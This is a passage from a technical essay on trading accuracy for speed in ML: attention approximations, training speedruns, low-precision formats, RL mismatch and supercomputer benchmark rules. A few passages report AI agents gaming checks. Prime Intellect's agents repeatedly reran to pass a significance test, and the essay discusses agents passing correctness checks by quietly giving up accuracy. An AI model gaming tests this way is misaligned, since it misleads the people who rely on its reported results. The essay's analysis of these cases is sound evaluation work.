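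Hendrycks and Gimpel's second approximation, x / (1 + e^(−1.702x)), is cruder, with an error of up to 0.020. Cook's *A simpler GELU activation function approximation* proposes 0.5x(1 + tanh 0.8x), which is off by up to 0.033. The paper suggests that this may make no difference in practice, since model weights rarely need high precision, but it offers no measurement. The comparison with weights is also doubtful, because rounding errors in many weights tend to cancel, whereas the formula makes the same error every time the same input occurs.

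Both versions might pass a check, because they stay within 0.01 of the exact form on inputs between 0 and 1, the range KernelBench uses for ReLU.

### Three ways to approximate attention

Exact attention, including FlashAttention, compares every token with every other, so its compute grows with N² for N tokens. Approximate methods make fewer comparisons or replace them with something that takes less compute.

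| Method | What it drops | Growth of the cost | When the error is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | Differences between tokens that it merges into r summaries | N × r | Each token needs one particular other token |
| Kernel-based | The exact exponential in the weights | N | A few tokens should dominate |
| Sparse | All but k tokens for each query | N × k, plus the cost of choosing them | Many tokens matter a little |

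Low-rank attention assumes that a matrix of rank r, with r much smaller than N, can closely approximate the N × N table of attention weights. If each token has to copy from a different token, the table has a single 1 in every row and column, so it has full rank. Even with r = N/2, the best approximation has a squared error equal to half the sum of the table's squared entries.

**Kernel-based attention**, also known as linear attention, replaces e^(q·k), where q is the query vector of one token and k the key vector of another, with a product φ(q)·φ(k) for some simple function φ. (The word "kernel" here is a mathematical term and has nothing to do with GPU programs.) The numerator of the attention formula then becomes

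Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼ.

The sum on the right doesn't involve q, so the program can compute it once and reuse it for every query. A simple choice of φ replaces e^x with 1 + x. Suppose one token has a score of 5 and a thousand others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 148/1,148, or 13%. The approximation gives it 6/1,006, or 0.6%. Better choices of φ reduce this error but require more computation.

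Some recent models, such as Qwen3.5, include linear-attention layers from the start of training. These layers are part of the model's specification, so they aren't approximations. A linear-attention layer can introduce approximation error only when someone puts it into a model trained with softmax attention.

**Sparse attention** keeps the ordinary formula but applies it to a selected set of tokens. If the dropped tokens had a total softmax weight of ε, then

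exact output − sparse output = ε × (average over dropped tokens − average over kept tokens),

where both averages use the softmax weights. The error is small if the dropped tokens had little weight, or if their average happens to resemble that of the kept ones.

If one of 8,192 tokens scores 15 points above the rest, keeping only that token drops 0.25% of the weight, but if the gap is 8 points, doing so drops 73%.

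The formula also shows why random test inputs are a poor check. If a test fills the queries, keys and values with random numbers between 0 and 1, all 8,192 tokens receive similar weights. Ignoring every second token drops half the weight, but the values in the two halves have almost the same average. With 64 numbers per vector, the outputs are near 0.5 and typically change by about 0.003, well within a tolerance of 0.01.

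### How much quality sparse attention loses

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six sparse attention methods on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, not retrained for sparsity. The nine tasks ranged from finding one fact in a long text to combining information scattered through it. At a sparsity of 0.95, a program computes only a twentieth of the attention scores.

Sparsity did little harm to performance on questions about a single passage. On tasks that required several separate facts, performance got substantially worse at a sparsity of 0.8 to 0.9. On tasks that required counting across the whole text or following a chain of clues, some methods already did worse at 0.5 to 0.67. Nawrot and colleagues warn that averaging over tasks hides these failures. The pattern fits the error formula, since the weight is probably spread over many tokens when a task draws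 on the whole text.

Joshi, Dixit and colleagues are much more optimistic in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026). They report that Qwen3.5-27B performs nearly as well when it reads only one token in fifty as when it reads them all. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, the smaller ones did worse. On a set of hard retrieval tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 60 to 38, while the 72-billion-parameter model stayed within 3 points of its score with every token.

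Part of the disagreement comes from how the programs choose tokens. Joshi and colleagues mainly used an "oracle", which computes all the exact scores and then keeps the tokens with the highest ones. This isolates the effect of dropping tokens, but it saves none of the work of computing scores. The methods Nawrot and colleagues tested have to estimate which tokens matter, so their results also include errors from wrong estimates.

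The speed measurements show how expensive the choice can be. Joshi and colleagues timed sparse attention on an H100 GPU against FlashInfer, a library with fast exact attention. For a context of 128,000 tokens and 16 requests at once, they found these speedups:

| Tokens kept | Attention alone | With a practical method of choosing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.21 | 1.31 |
| 1 in 50 | 10.54 | 2.46 |
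| 1 in 100 | 20.09 | 2.81 |

The paper's headline speedup of 10 comes from the middle column. With a single request and one token in ten selected, the complete method ran slower than exact attention. The selection method was untuned, and a lighter one should do better. But the quality results come mainly from the oracle, while the last column comes from a different selection method, so the two sets of results don't describe the same system.

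Joshi and colleagues also argue for sparsity on theoretical grounds. Attention compresses N weights into an output of d numbers. When d is much smaller than N, different sets of weights can produce the same output, so exact attention already loses information. This is true, but it doesn't mean that a program may leave tokens out. The sum of a thousand numbers doesn't reveal the individual numbers either, but omitting half of them still changes the sum.

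Brief retraining may help. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a conversion to sparse attention that takes about a hundred training steps. For each query, the method keeps enough tokens to reach a set share of the attention weight, which controls ε more directly than keeping a fixed number of tokens. The paper reports nearly unchanged accuracy, with speedups of up to 9.36× for reading a million-token prompt and about 2× for generating text. Because retraining produces a new model, its owner has to evaluate it as a new model.

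Longer texts may tolerate more sparsity, though the evidence is mixed. When Nawrot and colleagues kept 5% of the scores, the average loss fell from about 33% of the full model's performance at 16,000 tokens to 20% at 64,000. *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling* (2025) found that attention weights concentrate on a smaller share of tokens as texts grow. But Joshi and colleagues saw no such gain on a question-answering benchmark when they increased the text length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

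### Loop perforation

Researchers in approximate computing have long treated accuracy as something a user can trade for speed. One of their best-known techniques is loop perforation, which makes a program run only some of a loop's iterations, such as every second one. Sidiroglou, Misailovic and colleagues built a system that finds suitable loops automatically (*Managing Performance vs. Accuracy Trade-offs With Loop Perforation*, 2011).

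Before the search starts, the user has to supply a measure of output quality, a limit on how far the output may change, and a set of representative inputs. For m output values o₁, …, oₘ, the change is

(1/m) × Σᵢ wᵢ |oᵢ − ôᵢ| / |oᵢ|,

where ôᵢ is the output of the perforated program and wᵢ is the importance of that value. For a video encoder, the two values are picture quality and compression. The system perforates one loop at a time and discards any change that crashes the program, fails to speed it up, introduces memory errors or exceeds the limit. It then tries combinations of the remaining loops.

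Sidiroglou and colleagues selected the loops on training inputs and checked them on new ones. With a limit of 10%, the results were:

| Program | Speedup (output change), training inputs | Speedup (output change), new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoding | 3.25 (9.31%) | 3.19 (10.3%) |
| Body tracking | 6.89 (6.19%) | 4.81 (6.58%) |
| Pricing of swaptions (a financial contract) | 5.08 (1%) | 5.05 (0.2%) |
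| Image search | 1.16 (10%) | 1.07 (7.90%) |
| Chip layout | 1.91 (7.14%) | 1.46 (7.88%) |
| Pricing of stock options | 33 (0%) | 28.9 (0%) |
| Clustering | 5.51 (0.54%) | 4.87 (1.71%) |

Programs can exceed the limit on new inputs. The video encoder did so slightly, and with a stricter limit of 2.5% its output changed by 5.15%. The speedup of 33 came from a perforated loop that repeated the same calculation many times, apparently to give the benchmark more work to do. Skipping the repeats didn't change the result, so this speedup involved no approximation.

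The researchers left out two programs because they couldn't work out what the output files meant, so they couldn't sensibly measure quality. They also write that compilers, databases and operating systems often have strict correctness requirements that leave little room for perforation. *Quality of Service Profiling* (Misailovic, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by largely the same group, used approximation more cautiously, to show developers where trading accuracy for speed might be worthwhile.

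An agent that approximates within a kernel benchmark's tolerance also stays within a limit set beforehand, but this only partly resembles the work of Sidiroglou and colleagues. They measured properties of the finished output that its users care about, on realistic inputs, and the user chose the limit knowing that the program would approximate. A kernel test usually checks one component's output on random numbers. Passing it doesn't establish that anyone agreed to trade accuracy for speed, unless the task says that approximate algorithms are welcome, as KernelBench's original rules did.

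### Approximate top-k at Anthropic

An approximation can also cause unintended problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One involved an approximate algorithm that helps select the next token.

Claude computes a probability for every possible next token and draws from the most likely ones, whose probabilities typically add up to 99% or 99.9%. Finding the most likely tokens is called top-k. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate version of top-k. It was designed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they should hardly affect the text.

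In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most likely token because of mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most likely. For example, a probability of 0.3010 becomes 0.30078 in BF16. If one step sets a cutoff at 0.3010 and another compares it with the BF16 value, the most likely token falls below the cutoff and is dropped. A tiny rounding difference can cause a large error when it changes a yes-or-no decision.

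Anthropic had added a workaround for a precision problem. In late August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that fixed the problem, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in the approximate top-k operation. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

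The postmortem dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Anthropic rolled it back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after about ten days. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, because user reports matched the bug. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. The two unrelated bugs overlapped with this one, so nobody can say how much of the overall decline it caused.

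During the investigation, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer too slow to use. It switched to exact top-k and moved some other steps to FP32, which it says had a "minor efficiency impact".

The approximation as designed was probably acceptable, and the compiler was at fault. The FP64 test might not have caught the bug, because it checks the method, and the bug arose when the compiler translated the method for one kind of chip. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. An exact operation is still easier to check because any wrong token is evidence of a bug, whereas engineers must first decide which wrong tokens to expect from an approximate one.

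### Does only the final quality matter?

Nawrot and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that users should care only about the final result. They found that a large model with sparse attention often beats a smaller model with exact attention at the same estimated cost. Someone with a fixed budget would then be better off with the approximation, even though its attention outputs are less accurate.

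The usual objection to approximation is that small errors compound. A model with 60 layers that generates 25,000 tokens runs its attention step 1.5 million times, while a test of one attention kernel covers a single run. If an approximation causes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 tokens, the chance of at least one is 0.5% in a 500-token answer but 22% in a 25,000-token answer.

In practice, models recover from many of their mistakes. Joshi and colleagues tested sparse attention on competition mathematics, where answers averaged about 25,000 tokens, and saw little change in quality. They also tested it in a coding agent that took dozens of steps per task. On the 58 tasks where every version produced a patch that the test could score, the agent solved 45 with exact attention, 46 when keeping one token in five, and 44 when keeping one in fifty.

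That comparison leaves out runs in which the agent ran out of steps without submitting anything, where compounding errors might well show up. With those runs included, exact attention solved 50 of 70 tasks and each sparse version solved 47. Joshi and colleagues explain that the sparse agents got stuck repeating commands slightly more often. A difference of three tasks is too small to establish a real loss, but it is a reason to test long tasks and count the unfinished runs.

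Damage is also harder to detect when a model recovers from its errors. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Approximations can interact too. Nawrot and colleagues didn't test sparse attention together with lower-precision weights, although deployed systems often combine such techniques.

Judging an approximation by final quality requires testing the whole model, on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Library developers can't do this for a component, so it is safer for them to offer the approximation as a separate option with a stated error, as MLX does with its function gelu_approx, and let the model's owner decide whether to use it.

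## What changes when the target is a trained model's loss?

An approximation added to a finished model has to preserve what that model already does. Training from scratch involves no existing behavior to preserve, so the training code can use any arithmetic that produces a good enough model. In training speedruns, whoever trains a model to a fixed level of quality in the least time holds the record.

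### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known speedrun began in 2024 and trains a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100 GPUs. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) publish the rules and records in its code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. This loss is the average of −ln p over text the model hasn't trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or 3.8%. The target matches the loss of Andrej Karpathy's GPT-2 reproduction, which took 45 minutes to train.

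Contestants may not change the streams of training and validation tokens or use extra compiler settings. They must also submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target of 3.28. If the true average were above 3.28, runs this good would turn up less than 1% of the time. Submissions that only make the same training code run more efficiently don't need this test. Apart from these restrictions, according to the rules, "anything and everything is fair game".

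METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's automated research system had reached 77.5 seconds, 2.2 seconds below the previous best.

Several of the records listed by Jordan and colleagues rounded more coarsely, skipped work or approximated:

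| Record | Change | Minutes before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps the layers' intermediate results in BF16 | 8.2 → 7.8 |
| 13 | Starts with short attention windows and widens them during training | 5.03 → 4.66 |
| 19 | Multiplies in FP8 in the output layer, plus two other changes | 3.4 → 3.142 |
| 30 | Drops one layer of the network | 2.731 → 2.717 |
| 37 | Computes the training loss in BF16 | 2.495 → 2.483 |
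| 39 | Updates some parameters only every other step, with smaller batches | 2.476 → 2.447 |

When the target is a trained model's loss, dropping a layer is legitimate because the specification covers only the data, the hardware and the final loss, and contestants publish their changes. In a kernel benchmark, dropping a layer without saying so would replace the task with a different one.

Lower precision accounts for little of the overall gain. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis of the records, estimates that everything other than doing fewer operations contributed a factor of about 1.1. But record 6, which split the optimizer's work across the GPUs, and record 7, which upgraded PyTorch, together cut the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, a factor of 1.27. Either later changes offset part of that gain by using the hardware less efficiently, or the operation counts, which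 Claude and Codex estimated, are somewhat off.

### Muon's deliberate inaccuracy

Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon relies on an approximation so rough that it would fail any ordinary correctness check.

For each weight matrix, the gradient, smoothed over recent steps, is also a matrix, G. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. If a few of G's singular values are much larger than the rest, using G directly as the update mostly changes the weights in those few directions. Muon evens this out by setting every singular value to 1. If G = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, Muon's update is UVᵀ.

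Computing this decomposition at every step would have made Muon too slow to be useful, according to Jordan and colleagues. Muon instead scales G so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies a Newton–Schulz iteration five times in BF16:

X′ = aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

This takes only matrix products, which tensor cores do quickly. Each step replaces every singular value s with as + bs³ + cs⁵, which is easy to follow by hand. The next table compares Muon's iteration with a textbook version, which replaces s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Both columns assume exact arithmetic.

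| Starting singular value | Correct result | Textbook iteration, five steps | Muon, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.47 |

The textbook iteration gets large singular values right but multiplies small ones by only about 1.5 per step. Muon's iteration multiplies small ones by about 3.4 but never converges. A singular value that starts at exactly 1 goes to 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and 0.70 over five steps. Jordan and colleagues report that the values end up between 0.68 and 1.13, and found by experiment that this spread hardly matters.

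Muon's update would fail a test that compared it with the exact one. For a 768 × 768 matrix, entries of the exact result are typically 0.036 in size. An error of 30% changes them by about 0.011, so many entries would fall outside even KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. Switching to FP64 wouldn't help, because the error comes from the polynomial.

The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate update improves training. In *What's Muon?*, leloykun complains that the original coefficients add a lot of noise to the singular values. Record 38 replaced the iteration with a different approximation, Polar Express, and saved about 0.4 seconds. But in a speedrun experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, one of the models, Kimi K3, worked out coefficients that bring the singular values closer to 1, and training got worse.

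PyTorch now includes Muon, with five steps and the original coefficients as defaults. Anyone who writes a faster kernel for PyTorch's version will therefore compare its output with the approximation, a test that the exact decomposition would fail.

### How many runs does a difference of 0.002 take?

Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different losses, mainly because their random starting weights differ. This variation can make it hard to detect a small increase in loss caused by a speedup.

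The size of the noise follows from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which ran 18 AI models on a variant of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. (On that track, a faster number format gains nothing.) Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs beat 3.27859, a margin that it says leaves roughly one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. For a normal distribution, one in a thousand corresponds to 3.09 standard errors, so the standard deviation of a single run must be about

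σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

Suppose a program's true average loss is δ below the target. To have a 90% chance of proving this at the 1% level, its author needs about

n = (2.33 + 1.28)² × (σ/δ)²

runs. The 2.33 comes from the 1% level and the 1.28 from the 90% chance. With δ = 0.002, this gives 13.0 × 0.42 = 5.5, so six runs. Comparing two programs takes twice as many runs of each, because both averages are noisy.

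| True difference in loss | Runs to prove one program meets the target | Runs of each program to tell two apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.002 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 44 |

Someone who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs a few more, especially in the first row. Running both programs with the same random seed reduces the number of runs needed. Rerunning a recipe on one seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPU arithmetic isn't fully repeatable. That noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so comparisons on a shared seed can resolve smaller differences with the same number of runs. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the models about the noise within a seed, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs.

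A significance test gives much less protection against someone who keeps trying. A program that only just misses the target has nearly a 1% chance of passing each time, and a hundred independent attempts give it almost a 63% chance of passing at least once. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, far more than a human hobbyist would. Agents in the company's earlier experiments abused the number of samples to pass the test, so the company fixed the seeds and the number of runs.

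Other competitions also require a minimum gain. According to *record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a new entry must beat the leader by at least 0.005 and pass a significance test at p < 0.01. A minimum gain would matter more if speedruns became training environments for AI models, as Bakouch (2026) suggests in *the era of (auto) research*. He would reward a model for beating the last record, and without a minimum gain the model would sometimes be rewarded for luck.

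### An FP8 change that no one tested

The exemption for changes that only affect efficiency has already allowed a small drop in quality. Jordan's rules of early 2025 required the statistical test for every submission. By the time of records 22 to 25, the rules waived it for submissions that did not change the machine learning, and all four qualified for the waiver. The holder of record 24 later ran the statistics and found that records 23 and 24, and probably the other two, had an average loss of 3.281.

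Jordan probably caused the fault himself. While re-timing record 21 on a newer version of PyTorch, he also changed the constants that convert the output layer to FP8, expecting a slight improvement. He let the records stand because the fault was probably his and easy to fix. That seems fair, since the four records built on the same re-timed code and their order is probably right.

Still, a loss difference of 0.001 is large by the standards of this competition. Prime Intellect's baseline had qualified on the official leaderboard at 3,250 training steps but needed 3,290 to meet the company's stricter threshold. Those 40 extra steps are 1.2% of the run and lowered the loss by at most about 0.0014. At roughly that rate, lowering the loss by 0.001 takes nearly 1% of the training time, while records 23 and 24 each improved the time by about 0.4%.

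Any change of rounding can affect what a model learns, so only changes that leave every bit the same can safely be exempted from the test. The exemption treated the choice of FP8 constants as an implementation detail, even though that choice can change rounding.

### Spending somebody else's margin

When a record beats the target comfortably, the next contestant can trade some of that margin for speed. Suppose the current program averages a loss of 3.276, and someone moves another layer to FP8, which makes training 1% faster but raises the loss to 3.279. The new program still meets the target, so it sets a record.

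By the exchange rate above, stopping the old program earlier, at a loss 0.003 higher, should save 2 or 3% of the time. The FP8 change was therefore worse than stopping early, although the record table would list it as an improvement.

The fair way to test whether a particular approximation helps is to compare the new program with the old one, shortened until it too only just reaches a loss of 3.28. The shortened program serves the same purpose as a matched baseline in a kernel test. The speedrun's rules don't require this comparison, and the competition doesn't need it, because the total reduction from 45 minutes is real whichever contestant gets the credit.

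### Damage that the loss doesn't measure

The validation loss is an average over about 10.5 million tokens, so it can barely change even when the loss on a small fraction of them changes a lot. If a coarser format divides the probability of the correct token by e (about 2.7) on one token in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only 0.001. Those tokens might be rare names or digits that somebody cares about.

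A program can also reach the target loss without doing what its authors think it does. The AI agent Station, which holds a share of record 72, found that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting for the attention window. According to METR, human contestants had overlooked this bug for months while the program kept reaching the target.

Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. But when they scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 instead of the $576 that Karpathy's version cost. The October 2024 version predates all the lower-precision records in the table. On the speedrun's medium-sized track, one record removed the FP8 output layer, among other changes, and was faster than its predecessor.

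A broader target covers some of these gaps. Nanochat, Karpathy's later project, measures the time needed to match GPT-2's CORE score, which combines 22 evaluations. In January 2026, Karpathy needed 3.04 hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training in FP8 then cut this to 2.91 hours.

Nanochat's guide, *fp8 training*, claims that FP8 typically speeds up training by 30–40% and gives models of equivalent quality. Both claims are hard to reconcile with that record, which was only 4% faster. If the steps really ran 30–40% faster, the FP8 run must have needed about 24–34% more training to reach the same score. More likely, the speedup was smaller for this model. Nanochat does sensibly evaluate every model in BF16, with FP8 switched off, so that the coarse format can't distort the measurement.

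### FP8 and FP4 in large training runs

Commercial models are too expensive to train six or eight times, so developers usually train one model in each format and compare the loss curves. Before training its V3 model mostly in FP8, DeepSeek tested the method on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. It reported that the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix products in FP4. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of the training, and the gap grew to a little over 1.5% near the end.

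| Matrix products mostly in | Parameters | Training tokens | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, against BF16 | 16 billion and 230 billion | about 1 trillion each | below 0.25% |
| FP4, against FP8 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | below 1%, then just over 1.5% |

A 0.25% gap at a loss of 3.28 is 0.008, several times the differences that speedrunners argue about. Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on how else the saved time could be used. A developer who finishes sooner in FP4 can train on more tokens, so the relevant comparison is between the best models that each format produces for the same money. Comparing only speeds, or only losses after equal numbers of tokens, leaves out part of this tradeoff.

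### When the generator and the trainer disagree

In ordinary pretraining, rounding errors affect how the model reaches the target loss, but the training text stays the same. In reinforcement learning, a faster number format can also change the data the model learns from.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. An inference engine, a program built for fast text generation, generates the answers, a grader scores them, and a separate training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The standard update assumes that training is "on-policy", meaning that the answers are sampled from the same probabilities that the trainer is adjusting. The engine has the same weights as the trainer, but it uses different kernels and often lower precision, so its probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's.

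Suppose the trainer gives answer A a probability of 60% and B 40%, while the engine generates A 62% of the time. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each time the engine produces A, the update raises A's score in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each time it produces B, the update lowers A's score in proportion to 0.6. With matching probabilities, these cancel:

0.60 × 0.4 − 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.

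With the engine's probabilities, they don't:

0.62 × 0.4 − 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.02.

The trainer keeps pushing the model towards A because of a rounding difference. Most methods subtract the average reward first, which removes the drift in this example but doesn't generally remove the bias when rewards differ.

Long answers make the mismatch much worse because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two programs' token probabilities differ by a random 1% on each of 10,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by a factor of about e^(0.01 × √10,000), or 2.7. If they differ by 0.1% per token but always in the same direction, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

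In an experiment in the Thinking Machines post on nondeterminism, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers didn't correct for the mismatch between the engine and the trainer. Training ran smoothly when they corrected for it, and also when they made the two produce bitwise identical results.

The usual correction multiplies each update by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's. In the example, the factors are 0.60/0.62 for A and 0.40/0.38 for B, and they bring the average back to zero. But with long answers the ratio can become very large, and a single answer can dominate an update. Implementations usually cap the ratio, which brings back some of the bias.

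If the two programs agree bit for bit, no correction is needed, but this requires kernels that always add in the same order, which tend to be slower. In 2025, Penghui Qi and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of running both programs in FP16 instead of BF16, and reported more stable training. FP16 rounds eight times more finely, so the two programs' probabilities are closer. But its range is narrow, so the trainer has to scale up small gradients to keep them from becoming zero.

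LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) instead uses FP8 for both generation and training. The format is coarser, but the engine and the trainer round similarly. FP8 numbers need scale factors. Restricting these to powers of two saves time but adds rounding noise, which can build up until training diverges, so LMSYS keeps the scale factors in FP32 during training.

For the engine's kernels, agreement with the trainer can therefore matter more than accuracy. A kernel that moved the engine's probabilities closer to their exact values could make training worse if the trainer kept its old rounding. The speedup from a faster engine should be measured by the time training takes to reach a given reward, including any correction. Tokens per second is a poor measure of that speedup if the run later collapses.

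### Asking agents to speed up training

In two well-known tests, AI agents have to make training code faster. The older test is in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR), a set of seven research-engineering tasks that 61 human experts also attempted. In the task "Optimize LLM Foundry", the agent has to make a finetuning script (one that trains an existing model further) run faster without changing the script's behaviour.

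Requiring a training script to keep the same behaviour is much stricter than the rules of a speedrun. A contestant who drops a layer or changes the batch size has changed the script's behaviour, even if the finished model is just as good. Lower precision is harder to classify because it leaves the method alone but changes every weight slightly. Whether it counts as the same behaviour depends on how closely the trained models have to agree.

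Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible "while still passing the same correctness checks". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

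Anthropic doesn't explain what the correctness checks compare, or whether Claude may change the number format. If the checks cover only the final loss, the 52× speedup could legitimately include gains from coarser rounding and approximate steps. If they compare intermediate values closely, nearly all of the speedup must come from doing the same computation more efficiently. Prime Intellect says Anthropic's test runs on a CPU node, so tensor-core gains from TF32 or FP8 probably don't contribute, though some server CPUs also multiply BF16 matrices faster than FP32 ones.

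Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. It considers the comparison between models more informative, since the task and the checks stay the same. That comparison shows that newer models are better at this task, but part of the improvement could come from learning how much accuracy they can give up and still pass the checks. The comparison with the human is fair only if the human knew that the same loss of accuracy was allowed.

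## How have established benchmarks drawn the line?

Benchmark organizers faced this question decades before it came up for AI agents. They were ranking machines from rival manufacturers, each with an incentive to choose the easiest arithmetic, so they wrote rules for what an entrant may change.

Using lower precision to make results look faster was already a familiar temptation in 1991, when David Bailey, a mathematician at NASA's Ames Research Center, published the satirical list *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers*. His first piece of advice is to quote only 32-bit results, and better still to compare them with other people's 64-bit results. Timing a TF32 kernel against a full-FP32 baseline is much the same comparison.

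Another of Bailey's tricks inflates the operation count. Manufacturers usually rate supercomputers in operations per second, and a wasteful program can reach a high rate. If it does four times as many operations as necessary at twice the usual rate, it takes twice as long to finish, but its quoted speed doubles.

### LINPACK fixes the method

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on the LINPACK benchmark. The version for large parallel machines, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves n linear equations in n unknowns, Ax = b, where A is a matrix of random numbers. Its score is essentially ⅔n³ divided by the running time.

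According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the solver "must conform to LU factorization with partial pivoting" and do ⅔n³ + O(n²) operations in double precision, which means FP64. LU factorization splits the matrix into two triangular ones. Partial pivoting reorders the rows along the way, so that the program avoids dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The O(n²) term leaves room for minor extra work. The page names three things that this rule excludes:

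- fast matrix multiplication, such as Strassen's method
- solving in lower precision and then refining the solution
- "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic"

TOP500 (2026) explains in its call for entries that the method is fixed "to provide a comparable set of performance numbers across all computers". One level of Strassen's method, for example, removes up to an eighth of the multiplication work, so a program using it could finish in seven-eighths of the time. If the score were still calculated from ⅔n³ operations, it would rise by 14%, although the machine worked no faster. If the score were calculated from the operations actually done, it would stay the same, even though the user got the solution sooner. Fixing the method avoids both problems, but HPL then measures how fast a machine does a prescribed job, which can differ from how soon it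 could solve the equations.

A correctness check can't enforce such a rule. HPL accepts a solution x if

‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) < 16 × n × 2^(−53),

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a vector or matrix. The left side shows how badly x fails the equations, relative to the numbers in them. For a million unknowns the limit is about 1.8 × 10^(−9), some thirty times smaller than FP32's unit roundoff. A plain FP32 solution would normally fail, but a low-precision solution with refinement can pass.

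The organizers therefore need other evidence of the method. TOP500 checks a random sample of entries with the sites that run the machines. Scores can also be compared with the hardware's peak rate. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the list, has an FP64 peak of 2.736 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), so a higher HPL score would mean that it had not done all the counted operations in FP64.

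HPC Challenge, a suite of supercomputer tests that includes HPL, also bars Strassen's method in HPL because it changes the operation count. In the other tests, entrants may use a different algorithm if they disclose it, it passes the verification test, and it is "as robust as the baseline algorithm". The last condition covers inputs that the verification test doesn't contain, and a committee judges whether an algorithm meets it.

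### HPL-MxP fixes the accuracy of the answer

As manufacturers built chips for AI, which do far more operations per second in low-precision formats, excluding those formats left more of the hardware's speed unmeasured. HPL-MxP is a separate benchmark for such hardware. It lets entrants factor the matrix in low precision and then refine the solution until it passes HPL's accuracy test. The score uses the same operation count as HPL, and the measured time includes refinement.

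TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives these results for June 2026:

| Machine | HPL (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

The HPL scores still stood in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported no change in the top ten. At these rates, El Capitan would solve a system with 20 million unknowns in about 49 minutes under HPL's rules and a little over five minutes under HPL-MxP's. LineShine, which has no low-precision accelerators, ranks first on HPL and fourth on HPL-MxP.

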